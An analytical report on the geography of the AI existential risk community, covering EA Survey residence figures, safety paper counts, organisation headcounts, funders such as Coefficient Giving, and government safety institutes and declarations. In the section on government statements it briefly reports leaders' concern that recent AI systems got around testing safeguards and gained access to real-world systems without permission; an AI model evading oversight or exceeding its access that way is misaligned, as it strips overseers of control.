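# Where the AI existential risk community and its funders are based, and what that shows

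## The dispute, and what surveys of the community show

The AI existential risk community consists of the researchers, organisations, campaigners and donors whose aims include reducing the chance that advanced AI causes human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Most of its members live in the United States, Britain and other rich Western countries, as do the few donors who pay for much of the work. Some critics see this as a sign of parochialism, arguing that people from one place and one class have presented their own preoccupation as a concern of all humanity. Defenders often reply that the community is spreading to other parts of the world. Surveys can help settle where members live, but they cannot settle whether residence has any bearing on the truth of the concern.

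"Existential risk" includes human extinction and also futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control to AI systems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term into use in the early 2000s, and in 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, which studied such risks until it closed in 2024.

Much of the community grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good, and which also began largely in Oxford. Toby Ord and William MacAskill, both philosophers there, founded Giving What We Can in 2009 to recruit people to pledge part of their income to charity. The careers charity 80,000 Hours followed in 2011 and later moved to London, where the AI laboratory DeepMind was already based. An older and partly separate part of the community developed in the San Francisco Bay Area around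 the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which began in 2000, and the discussion site LessWrong, which grew up around the same people. OpenAI and Anthropic later set up in San Francisco, which gave people who wanted to work on the most advanced AI, or to influence those building it, another reason to live nearby.

### Where respondents live

Nobody keeps a membership roll, and the nearest thing to a census is the EA Survey, which a team at the research group Rethink Priorities has run at intervals since 2014 and which anyone can take. *Please Take the EA Survey 2024* (Sleegers and Moss, 2024) invited everyone who broadly identifies with effective altruism or is "at all engaged with the EA community, however loosely", and let one randomly drawn respondent direct a $1,000 donation. Rethink Priorities' *2024 version of the EA Survey*, a funding appeal, described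 plans to circulate the link through online forums, social media, local groups and partner organisations. In 2022 about 29% of respondents reached the survey through the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, 21% through 80,000 Hours, 7% through local groups, and less than 1% through LessWrong.

The 2024 survey received 2,078 responses, about 40% fewer than the roughly 3,570 in 2022. About three-quarters of the 2022 respondents whom the team could have recognised by login or email address did not reappear in 2024. Some will have left the movement, while others skipped the survey or used a different address, and the data do not show which.

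Of the people who answered in 2024, 34.4% lived in the United States and 13.5% in Britain. Another 32% lived elsewhere in Europe, with Germany (7.0%) and the Netherlands (5.8%) well ahead of the other countries there, and 20% lived in the rest of the world. London had the largest share of any city (6.7%), followed by the San Francisco Bay Area (5.7%), Washington (3.8%) and New York (3.3%). Those four places together account for slightly under a fifth of the sample, and a majority of respondents live outside the major hubs. The movement's people are therefore not concentrated in a few neighbourhoods of Oxford and Berkeley, though its jobs, money or influence could be.

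A fifth of respondents live in "the rest of the world", including Canada, with 4.8% of the sample, and Australia, with 3.9%. When a reader asked about low- and middle-income countries, meaning those below the World Bank's high-income threshold, the survey team replied that they make up about 7% of the sample, or around 145 people. Rich countries outside Europe must therefore account for at least 13 of the 20 percentage points. About half of the respondents in low- and middle-income countries live in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines. Respondents are scarce or absent across South East Asia, Africa and the Middle East.

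Low- and middle-income countries had 83% of the world's population in 2024 but supplied 7% of the survey sample. The World Bank's *Population, Total for Low and Middle Income Countries* puts their population at 6.72 billion, out of 8.14 billion in its *Population, Total for World*. A resident of a high-income country was roughly sixty times as likely to appear in the sample as a resident of a low- or middle-income one. The World Bank revises its income groups every July, but this has little effect on the comparison. Its *Who moves up and why?* (2026) reports that six countries moved up a group and none became high-income.

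Comparing the community with the world's population is a harsh test, because effective altruism recruits heavily at prestigious universities. Almost 80% of the respondents who named a university had attended one in the world's top 200, and nearly 30% had attended one in the top 25. The gap between rich and poor countries would look smaller if the community were compared with graduates of such universities, but the published figures are not detailed enough to calculate by how much. The university figures also give some support to the critics' complaint about class.

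### How much has changed

The distribution was much the same six years earlier. Neil Dullaghan's *EA Survey 2018 Series* reported that 36.3% of respondents were in the United States and 16.2% in Britain. The two countries' combined share has since fallen from 52.5% to 47.9%. Most of that decline happened before 2022, when 35% were in the United States and 14% in Britain. Rethink Priorities thinks the decline may have slowed or levelled off since then.

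The geographic mix changed more in the earlier years. Dullaghan reconstructed the movement's growth from the dates respondents said they had joined, and estimated that the American share fell from 49% in 2009 to 36% in 2018, while the share from countries outside the five largest (the United States, Britain, Germany, Canada and Australia) rose from 19% to 25%. This method misses everyone who joined and later left, so the result is suggestive at best. It fits the defenders' account of a widening movement, but much of the widening was in continental Europe, and the 2018 sample included very few people from outside rich countries, with 13 respondents from China and one each from Uganda, Angola, Pakistan, Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

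No region's share moved by more than about a point between the 2022 and 2024 surveys. If about three-quarters of the traceable 2022 respondents are missing from the 2024 data, the two samples consist largely of different people, which makes it less likely that the country shares are an accident of who answered in a given year. Both samples could still have the same bias, since the same websites and organisations recruited them.

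City rankings are less reliable. The Bay Area led in 2018 with 9% of respondents and has since fallen behind London, but an energetic local organiser can change a city's figure a good deal. When Sleegers and Moss announced the 2024 survey, one group organiser asked when it would close, to plan how to get members to fill it in. Rankings of countries by respondents per head are even less reliable. The survey team found that a small country can enter the top ten in one edition and have no respondents in the next.

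### Moving to the hubs

Figures on where respondents live don't show where they came from. In 2024, 34.1% of respondents living in Britain were originally from another country, as were 12.4% of those in the United States. Switzerland had by far the highest share, at 62%, mostly from Germany and then France. The share was about a third in the Netherlands, Canada and New Zealand, while almost all respondents living in Poland were originally from there.

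The community may be more global by origin than by residence, but the difference is limited. About 7% of the sample live in low- or middle-income countries, and immigrants to Britain and the United States make up about another 9%. Even if all those immigrants came from low- or middle-income countries, the two groups together would be only 16% of the sample. The real figure must be a good deal lower, because many of these moves are between rich countries. An Australian member commented under Dullaghan's report that Australian members have a running joke about a brain drain to Britain and America.

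Some poorer countries, though, have lost a large proportion of their community members to emigration. In 2022, 1.8% of respondents gave India as their country of origin, and less than half that share still lived there. The biggest flow was to the United States. Counting people who made that move as American is accurate about where the community is but misleading about whose experience it includes.

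Yi-Yang explored that experience in a small interview study. Yi-Yang did community-building work in Malaysia and had previously worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's core organisations. From the attendee list of an EA conference, Yi-Yang picked 43 people who seemed to have spent most of their lives in non-Western countries, then interviewed 21 of them and three people from outside that group. Three interviewees did not approve their summaries, and the other 21 accounts were published in July 2024. Most of these 21 people had lived mainly in South East, East or South Asia, though eight now lived in northern Europe and one in North America.

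Nineteen said that their dealings with Westerners in the movement were almost all neutral or positive, but 17 also described at least one bad encounter or subtle act of exclusion. Yi-Yang included in this category slights by other non-Western members and things people did to themselves, such as changing their accent. Four had found it hard to connect with Western members, four described demeaning treatment, and three mentioned the language barrier. Two found the application process for programmes in Western countries daunting. Some of the stories were about AI. One interviewee heard the organiser of an AI safety event say that the global south was not very important for AI safety, and thought that the position might be reasonable but that the organiser had put it unpleasantly. Another suspected that Western researchers thought their Chinese colleagues cared more about publications than safety.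 In a focus group that Yi-Yang wrote up the same month, one participant reported pressure to move to a hub.

None of this shows that the movement is unusually unwelcoming. Yi-Yang asked 14 of the interviewees to compare it with other settings, and seven found it about the same, five better and two worse. In the 2022 EA Survey, respondents outside Europe and the United States rated their satisfaction with the community at 7.4 out of 10, against 7.0 in both Britain and the United States. Both results miss anyone the movement had put off entirely, since they would not have been at the conference or on the mailing list. The interviews are better evidence of what kinds of friction exist than of how common they are.

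### Engagement and priorities

A count of heads treats a casual reader of the EA Forum and the director of a research institute as equals. The survey team also asks people how engaged they are, on a scale whose top level the questionnaire describes in terms of leading a group or working at an organisation aligned with the movement. In Britain 41% of respondents put themselves at that level, against 24% in the United States. Weighting each region by its engagement gives a rough idea of where the core of the movement lives:

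| Region | Share of respondents, 2022 | Share of respondents, 2024 | Highly engaged within the region, 2024 | Region's approximate share of all highly engaged respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 35% | 34.4% | 24% | 30% |
| Britain | 14% | 13.5% | 41% | 20% |
| Rest of Europe | 32% | 32% | 28% | 32% |
| Rest of the world | 19% | 20% | 25% | 18% |

Among the most committed respondents, Britain's share rises by about half, while everyone else's stays level or falls slightly. Oxford, where 72% of respondents are at the top level, accounts for some of this, but Britain stays significantly ahead of the United States even without it. London (49%) and Washington (51%) are also far above the average. The most committed part of the movement therefore looks less American than the movement as a whole, but hardly more global.

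Members rank causes in much the same order across regions. Global health and development and the risk from AI come near the top, and climate change and mental health near the bottom. These are differences of degree, since Rethink Priorities reported in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that at least half of respondents thought each listed cause deserved significant resources. Members in Britain and the rest of Europe rated AI risk higher than members in the United States or the rest of the world did. The survey team also scored how strongly people favour causes such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear security over global health and mental health. Britain scored about 0.18 points higher than the United States, on a measure where individuals within a country typically differ from the average by about one point.

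Even these small national differences do not last. In 2018 Dullaghan found that 14% of British respondents chose AI as their top cause, the lowest share among the main countries, compared with 20% of Americans and nearly 22% of Germans. By 2022 Britain was among the countries leaning most strongly towards AI. A fixed national temperament would hardly reverse in four years. Changes in which organisations were hiring, and where, seem a likelier explanation, though the survey does not test this directly.

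The similarity is weak evidence against the parochialism charge, because it does little to show that people reach the same priorities wherever they live. People join effective altruism partly because they already find its priorities persuasive, so agreement among members in different countries is little guide to what their neighbours think. The "rest of the world" in these comparisons also consists mostly of Canadians, Australians and residents of other rich countries. When a reader asked for separate results for low- and middle-income countries, the team promised to consider it but warned that Brazil, China and Afghanistan might have little in common.

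### Who is missing from the count

The EA Survey has no sampling frame, meaning a list of the whole population from which to draw respondents at random. A pollster who hears from too few young Americans can give more weight to the ones who answered, because the census records how many there are. Rethink Priorities says in its *Methodology* notes that nobody knows how much each group of effective altruists under-responds, so it can only test how much its results would change under different assumptions. It suspects that less engaged people are the most likely to be missing. The questionnaire and most of the movement's writing are also in English, which presumably reduces the number of respondents in places such as China and Latin America.

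Some biases run in the opposite direction. In a small or new community, nearly everyone may belong to one local group, and its organiser can get almost all of them to respond. Estonia, with well under two million people, supplied 1.9% of the 2024 sample. So the 7% for low- and middle-income countries could be too low or, less plausibly, too high. But only a very large error would change the basic picture. Members in those countries would have to be about sixty times less likely to respond than members in rich countries for those countries' true share of the movement to match their 83% share of the world's population.

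The more serious problem is that the survey covers effective altruists, who only partly overlap with the AI existential risk community. Many effective altruists have nothing to do with AI. Only 28.7% of respondents, fewer than 600 people, said that working full time on an impactful cause was their main way of doing good, and they include people who work on malaria or farm animals. Many of the others give money or are still building skills. There are also researchers who worry about AI catastrophe but have never thought of themselves as effective altruists. The survey probably misses a good number of them, since under 1% of its respondents came from LessWrong.

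A survey of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, would represent the AI existential risk community better than a survey of effective altruists. In *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report on a survey of about 125 alignment researchers for the company AE Studio. Around 80% were receiving funding for their work, and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. Men outnumbered women by nine to one, compared with about two to one in the team's separate sample of effective altruists. If the two groups differ that much by gender, they may well differ by country too.

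The published results do not settle this. A reader of the companion article, *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, suggested that geographic and cultural diversity might matter, both because different cultures could focus on different problems and because international policy depends on anticipating how others will react. The team replied that it had asked about geography to some extent but had largely left it out of the write-up, and offered a comparison between researchers in urban or semi-urban places and those living elsewhere. The anonymised responses are public, so someone could look further, but even a full breakdown by country would be imprecise. With a random sample of 125 people, an estimate that a third live in one country would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and this sample was not random. One respondent had found the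 survey in the chat channel of AI Safety Camp, a research training programme whose funding was then in doubt and which became the respondents' most popular choice for the donation. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from more than 4,000 AI researchers, but it covers the whole field, so most of its results concern people outside the existential risk community.

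## Where the papers, organisations and grants are

Records of papers, payrolls and grants don't depend on anyone filling in a questionnaire, so they avoid the EA Survey's main weakness. But the people who compile them rarely ask whether the work has anything to do with human extinction, and where the field appears to be based changes a good deal depending on how broadly they define AI safety.

### Papers

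The widest count comes from the Research Almanac, in which Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory tracks scientific articles by topic. Between 2019 and 2024, 21% of articles on AI safety had at least one author at an American organisation and 12% had one at a Chinese organisation. Germany followed with 5%, then Britain and India with 4% each. The American lead was larger among the top tenth of each year's articles by citations, of which 30% had an author at an American organisation and 16% had one at a Chinese organisation. But Tsinghua University in Beijing had the largest number of these highly cited articles, 145, compared with 126 for Carnegie Mellon.

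American output grew by 66% over the period, Chinese output by 365% and Indian output by 1,481%. India started from very little, and its articles average 13 citations against 48 for American ones. China's growth matters more. If Chinese and American output each grew at a steady yearly rate, Chinese organisations contributed to about 2,100 safety articles in 2024, close to the American total of about 2,500.

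Earlier editions of the same data seem to show a bigger change in the American share, from 40% in ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* to 30% a year later in ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*.

| Years covered | Safety articles | US share | Chinese share | US share, highly cited | Chinese share, highly cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
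| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (implied by the shares) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The underlying data must have changed between editions, so this can't be a clean trend. Thirty per cent of 45,000 is about 13,500 American articles for 2018 to 2023, but the next edition lists only 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. The second period drops 2018 and adds 2024, so for the total to fall that far, American organisations would need to have published over 1,600 more safety articles in 2018 than in 2024. Yet the latest edition shows their output rising by two-thirds from 2019 to 2024.

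Missing affiliations are a likely cause. ETO warns that some articles have no information about where their authors work, and it seems to include these articles in the total when it calculates each country's share. In the latest edition, the ten leading countries account for at most 56% of articles, and for less if some articles have authors in more than one of them. Other countries must account for some of the rest, but 44% is a lot to attribute to them. The 21% is therefore better read as a minimum. The ratio of the American share to the Chinese share should be more reliable, provided that affiliations go missing about equally often for both countries. It fell from 3.3 to 1.75 over the three editions, so there probably was a real shift towards China, though its size is uncertain.

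ETO also includes only articles with English titles or abstracts, which must lower the Chinese count. It uses what it calls "a very broad definition" of safety, which a machine-learning model applies with some false positives. Prominent research clusters in the first edition included gender bias, algorithmic fairness and data poisoning (corrupting the examples from which a system learns). The ten companies with the most safety articles include the car-parts maker Bosch but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Much of this work is valuable, but most of the people doing it would not consider themselves part of the AI existential risk community. The Almanac is therefore a poor guide to where people worry about extinction, though it is a decent guide to where they study the reliability and fairness of AI.

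The American share of safety research was about twice the American share of AI research as a whole, and the Chinese share about half, a comparison that no survey of the community can make. In ETO's *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, 18% of all AI articles had American authors, against 40% of safety articles in the same years. For China the figures were 25% and 12%. Safety research was therefore not American simply because AI research was. Nor was the surplus generally Western, since Europe's share was nearly the same in both, at 17% of all AI articles and 19% of safety articles. Both sets of figures come from the same collection of articles, so missing affiliations and the English-language filter should affect them in roughly the same way, unless Chinese researchers are unusually likely to write about safety in Chinese.

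A narrower count, from 2026, covers the 55,794 papers that the three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 onwards. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract, with separate categories for fairness, truthfulness and general explainability. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The compilers then searched the full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and found about 600 papers connected to at least one of them. Open Philanthropy, the San Francisco funder now called Coefficient Giving, was credited in 120 papers, and the next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10.

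Those numbers support the claim that one donor dwarfs the others, but 120 papers are only about 5% of the total. The community's share of the field is also shrinking. A tracked organisation or funder was involved in 5 of the 9 safety papers in 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 that the compilers could retrieve in 2026. Nine papers is a small sample, and the compilers chose the list of organisations themselves, so a new group in Bangalore or Shenzhen that they had not heard of would count as an outsider. They think they missed about a tenth of affiliations, which is far too little to explain the drop, though gaps in the list might explain some of it.

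The conference count does not record countries, so it doesn't show where the newcomers are based. It also leaves out the workshop papers, reports and blog posts in which the existential risk community publishes much of its work. Open Philanthropy surely funds more than 5% of that work.

### Organisations

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 1,100 people work full time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy, advocacy and similar work. It estimates staff numbers from the websites of organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool. Its lists don't give countries, and nobody seems to have published a headcount by country. Failure First's *AI Safety Organisations* assigns 117 organisations to 16 countries, but it is an unreliable basis for a count. For example, it includes one French company "only because user requested",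 with its safety mission unconfirmed.

Eleven organisations have 25 or more staff once the technical and policy lists are combined, with about 410 staff between them, or 37% of the total. Four have their headquarters in Britain and account for about 180 staff: the government's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. Four are in the San Francisco Bay Area, with about 125: Anthropic, OpenAI, the interpretability company Goodfire and METR, which tests what AI systems can do. The European AI Office in Brussels has 50. Apart Research and Epoch AI have 55 between them, working from several countries. None of the eleven has its headquarters outside the United States and Europe.

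Britain's lead over California fits its large share of the most engaged EA Survey respondents, but it could easily be an artefact. Google DeepMind and Anthropic are listed with 40 people each, which looks low for companies of their size. A member of the Leverhulme Centre said that perhaps a quarter of its 25 staff do relevant work, while a researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said it had 18 technical staff, compared with the 10 listed. People also don't always work where their organisation is headquartered. GovAI, for example, opened a London office in 2025 and planned a larger presence in Washington, to be closer to the officials it advises.

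The Berkeley researcher also said that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. The five recognisably Chinese entries have about 45 staff, or 4% of the total. That is probably too low, but headcounts are also a poor measure of some Chinese bodies. The China AI Safety and Development Association is listed with ten staff, whereas *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) describes it as a network of existing institutions with no staff and almost no budget, and argues that it works anyway. The notes come from an attempt in spring 2026 to map the whole field for MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley. In that mapping, the same few people appeared repeatedly in senior positions at several organisations, which makes double counting hard to avoid, and contractors, including the notes' author, did not appear at all.

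The field has grown beyond what its donors fund. Governments and companies employ about 260 of the 410 people at the eleven largest organisations. Philanthropy matters most for the other organisations, which include most of those explicitly focused on existential risk.

### Where the money comes from

A mid-2026 digest of AI safety funders estimates that in 2025 Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million, Longview Philanthropy $60 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $35 million and Macroscopic Ventures $30 million. Four smaller funders bring the total to roughly $554 million, of which Coefficient Giving gave 72%. The total counts some money twice, because these funders also make grants through one another, and several of the figures are guesses. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports a lower figure of $351 million for technical safety,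 security and fieldbuilding in 2025, up from $168 million in 2024. With that figure, its share would still be about 70%.

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which recommends charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to GiveWell (2017), it became independent in June 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy. When it took its current name in November 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) said it had directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014 and wanted to work with more donors. Tuna is in San Francisco, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), where Coefficient Giving is also based.

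The new donors still supply a minority of the money. Berger (2026), in *2025 Letter from the CEO*, reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, of which a little over $200 million came from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna. If its AI grants drew on outside donors in the same proportion, Moskovitz and Tuna, a couple in California, supplied between 55% and 60% of the philanthropic money for AI safety that year.

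The other large funders are more spread out. Longview began in London and mostly advises rich people on where to give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype. Macroscopic is a Swiss non-profit. The donors are not all American, but the main funders all come from high-income countries.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. On the digest's forecasts, its share would still fall to about 56%, mainly because Longview is on course to direct about $350 million and the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give $250 million. The field would then depend less on one couple, but not much less on the San Francisco area. Berger expects the AI boom to produce a surge in philanthropy, and many of the people it has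 enriched live in or near the city.

### Where the grants go

Money from San Francisco need not stay there. Coefficient Giving does not appear to publish its AI grants by country, and its public database gives the recipient, subject, amount and date of each grant but no location. Two extracts allow a rough check. One is a run of 25 grants, nearly all of them under the heading of risks from advanced AI, that Open Philanthropy listed in early 2025. The other is the 20 newest entries in Good Ventures' *Grants Database* in June 2025, minus four on housing, public health and science policy. That leaves 41 grants worth $83.9 million, with one amount unpublished. Sorted by where each recipient has its main base, they look like this:

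| Recipient's main base | Grants | Amount | Share of money | Largest recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 | $24.2 million | 29% | Center for a New American Security |
| Britain | 8 | $38.2 million | 45% | BlueDot Impact |
| Rest of Europe | 4 | $1.6 million | 2% | ML4Good |
| Australia | 1 | $0.6 million | 1% | Good Ancestors |
| Several countries, or unclear | 8 | $19.5 million | 23% | OpenMined |

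Britain ranks ahead of the United States only because of a single grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a London organisation that runs courses on AI safety. Without it, the British share falls to 21% and the American share rises to 41%. The ranking depends nearly as much on how the last row is counted, since most of the organisations in it have American roots. Counting them all as American would put the United States at 52% of the original total. No recipient is based in Africa, Asia or Latin America under any of these counts.

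The sample is small, with 41 grants from half a year, and a few very large awards can change the results. Open Philanthropy also gave $2 million to Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, which would have added Canada to the table had it been in the sample. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. That grant is nearly twice the value of the whole sample, so Resolution's location alone could determine which country comes first in 2026.

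A recipient's address can also be misleading. The Safe AI Forum began inside FAR.AI, a research organisation in Berkeley, and became an independent non-profit in 2025, as *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) recounts. It runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together Western and Chinese scientists and met near Oxford in 2023, then in Beijing and Venice in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave the forum $1,167,513 in two grants for its work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* page records another $450,000 specifically for the dialogues. A table like the one above would place all this funding in the West, although the dialogues would be pointless without the Chinese participants. BlueDot poses the same problem on a larger scale, since its courses reach people a long way from London, some through a partnership with a group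 in Buenos Aires. Counting grants by recipient is a fair way to find out who controls a budget, but it is much less useful for finding out who benefits.

Formal rules do not explain the pattern. Coefficient Giving's call for AI governance projects, with a deadline in January 2026, had no geographic restrictions, though according to the listing in *Request for Proposals*, charities outside the United States may face extra checks. It may matter more that the funder usually looks for opportunities itself instead of waiting for applications. It has also been speeding up, and approved $10 million for a new institute for mathematicians 12 days after the first conversation. Such speed presumably favours people the grantmakers already know or can easily vet, and most of those people live where the community is already large. There are no published data to test this.

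A Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin America's work on catastrophic AI risk in 2026 estimates that Coefficient Giving, the main funder of efforts to build up the field there, has provided roughly $800,000 across a handful of grants. This is one outsider's estimate, and it excludes smaller sums from other effective altruist sources. The University of Texas at Austin received more than that, $885,000, for AI safety research in just one of the 41 grants above.

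## Government institutes and local groups outside the West

Governments in Asia and Africa have joined international work on testing advanced AI, and people there and in Latin America have started their own safety groups. Defenders of the community can cite both as evidence that the concern is no longer just Western, though the strength of that evidence depends on what these institutes and groups actually do.

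### The International Network

Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. These government-backed bodies test advanced AI systems or study their risks. A year later, the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. According to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, the network began with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

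Three of the Network's ten members are Asian, a larger share than in the EA Survey, where at most 11% of respondents could live in Asia. But membership is a government's decision and doesn't show how many people work on the problem. The Network is as skewed toward high-income countries as the survey is. Kenya, the only low- or middle-income member, has less than 1% of the population of such countries. China and India, which together have more than a third of the world's people, are not members.

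The membership had not grown by July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) listed the same ten members in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members had renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain had taken over as coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to "evolving priorities" and presents public trust as a condition for people adopting AI. NIST, the US standards agency, emphasizes different aims in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). It wants the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

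The loss of the word "safety" may matter less than what the members produce. Their first guidance document covers how to choose a benchmark, make two evaluations comparable, and measure the full extent of a model's abilities. These skills are necessary for finding dangerous capabilities, and also for ordinary tasks such as choosing diagnostic software for a hospital. Separately, Singapore's institute has written about testing a whole AI system instead of the model alone, and Canada's has written about which details evaluators should keep secret, such as data from tests on chemical or biological weapons.

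### Institutes outside the Network

China sent representatives to the Bletchley and Seoul summits but did not join the Network. In February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit, a coalition of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its backers described as China's version of a safety institute. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* and found that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in international discussions. It does not appear to test models itself. Several of its members do, and their tests range from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether its answers damage China's national image.

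Some of the people behind CnAISDA are worried about human extinction. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University and China's only Turing Award winner, told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences warned the UN Security Council about extinction and signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in 2023. Singer and colleagues trace such concerns among Chinese technical experts back to at least the late 2010s. In 2021 China's science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI under human control. Contact with foreigners, through the 2023 statement and the Bletchley summit, also gave the subject more legitimacy in China.

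It is much less clear that the Chinese government shares the worry. Singer and colleagues think it supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions, and that its immediate priority is economic growth. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* likewise describes CnAISDA as having leading experts but facing obstacles in turning ambition into influence. CnAISDA still hosts events, including a workshop that, according to Tsinghua University, had more than 70 participants, among them conference delegates from Britain, the United States, India and South Korea.

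China has since set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which is based in Shanghai and is not a safety institute. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement, nearly three times as many as belong to the Network. Xinhua's *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) gives its aims as international cooperation and AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". These aims are so general that joining reveals very little about a government's view of catastrophic risk.

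India and France both announced their institutes in January 2025 and, like Canada, divided the work among several existing organisations. Singer and colleagues note that neither India nor France discussed the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control. They also found that attention to catastrophic risk had declined as the number of institutes grew, with CnAISDA an exception.

Brazil said at the Paris summit that it would build an institute focused on environmental applications. More than a year later it had not done so, according to the Brazilian researcher who mapped Latin America's safety work. Two Brazilian policy organisations, CEBRI and ITS Rio, have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute" that would advise the government but not regulate. It has no legal mandate or budget. The researcher found no operating institute in Latin America, and no bill or law there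 with a provision on loss of control.

New institutes are also still appearing in the West. Pralle, Frei and colleagues report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026) that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create one. It began as a "virtual" body drawing on the federal cybersecurity office and the network regulator, and a ministry spokesperson said in early August that this core was already at work. The decision seems to be mainly about cybersecurity. The government plans to widen the remit in a second phase, and some outside proposals would add loss of control and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but Pralle and colleagues say the eventual scope is unsettled. Germany also wants to join the international network of institutes, which would add another rich European country.

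A government might want an institute because of cyberattacks, biased software, sexual images of children or fear of missing out on a new industry. Having one is therefore weak evidence that anybody in that government worries about extinction. An institute's mandate and published tests are better evidence, and by that standard CnAISDA is a stronger sign of concern outside the West than India's institute, though it has far less capacity than Britain's. Opening announcements can also go out of date. France did not mention loss of control when it announced its institute in January 2025, but by November 2026 its president was hosting a declaration that did.

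### Statements by governments

In September 2026 a group of national leaders published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which concerns the most advanced AI models. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN member states to explore a new international institution that could set standards and convene governments when AI passes agreed levels of capability. The leaders noted that recent AI systems had got around testing safeguards and gained access to real-world systems without permission. They did not mention extinction, but they insisted that AI remain under human control.

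Press counts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries plus the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 names, but one is the Commission's president and two are Finnish, which leaves 20 countries. The count of 21 may include Finland twice. France is not on the Finnish list. The call remained open to new endorsements, so later lists may be longer.

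Eleven of the 20 countries are in Europe: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. Five are in Asia (Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates), two are in Africa (Kenya and South Africa), and the other two are Australia and Canada. Five of the 20 are low- or middle-income countries (Kazakhstan, Kenya, Moldova, South Africa and Türkiye). That is a quarter of the signatories, a far larger share than in the Network or the EA Survey, but the five have only about 3% of the population of all low- and middle-income countries.

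The Paris declaration followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. It is more explicit about the risk. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, covering dangerous misuse and "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". The developers who signed also promised to build in ways to shut their models down.

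The lists differ here too, this time because governments kept signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, with a warning that the list is still changing. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the same six. A day after the meeting, the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain. Sierra Leone is the only one below the high-income threshold.

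| | Network members, July 2026 | September 2026 call | Paris declaration, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| North America | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Asia, including the Middle East | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Africa | 1 | 2 | 1 |
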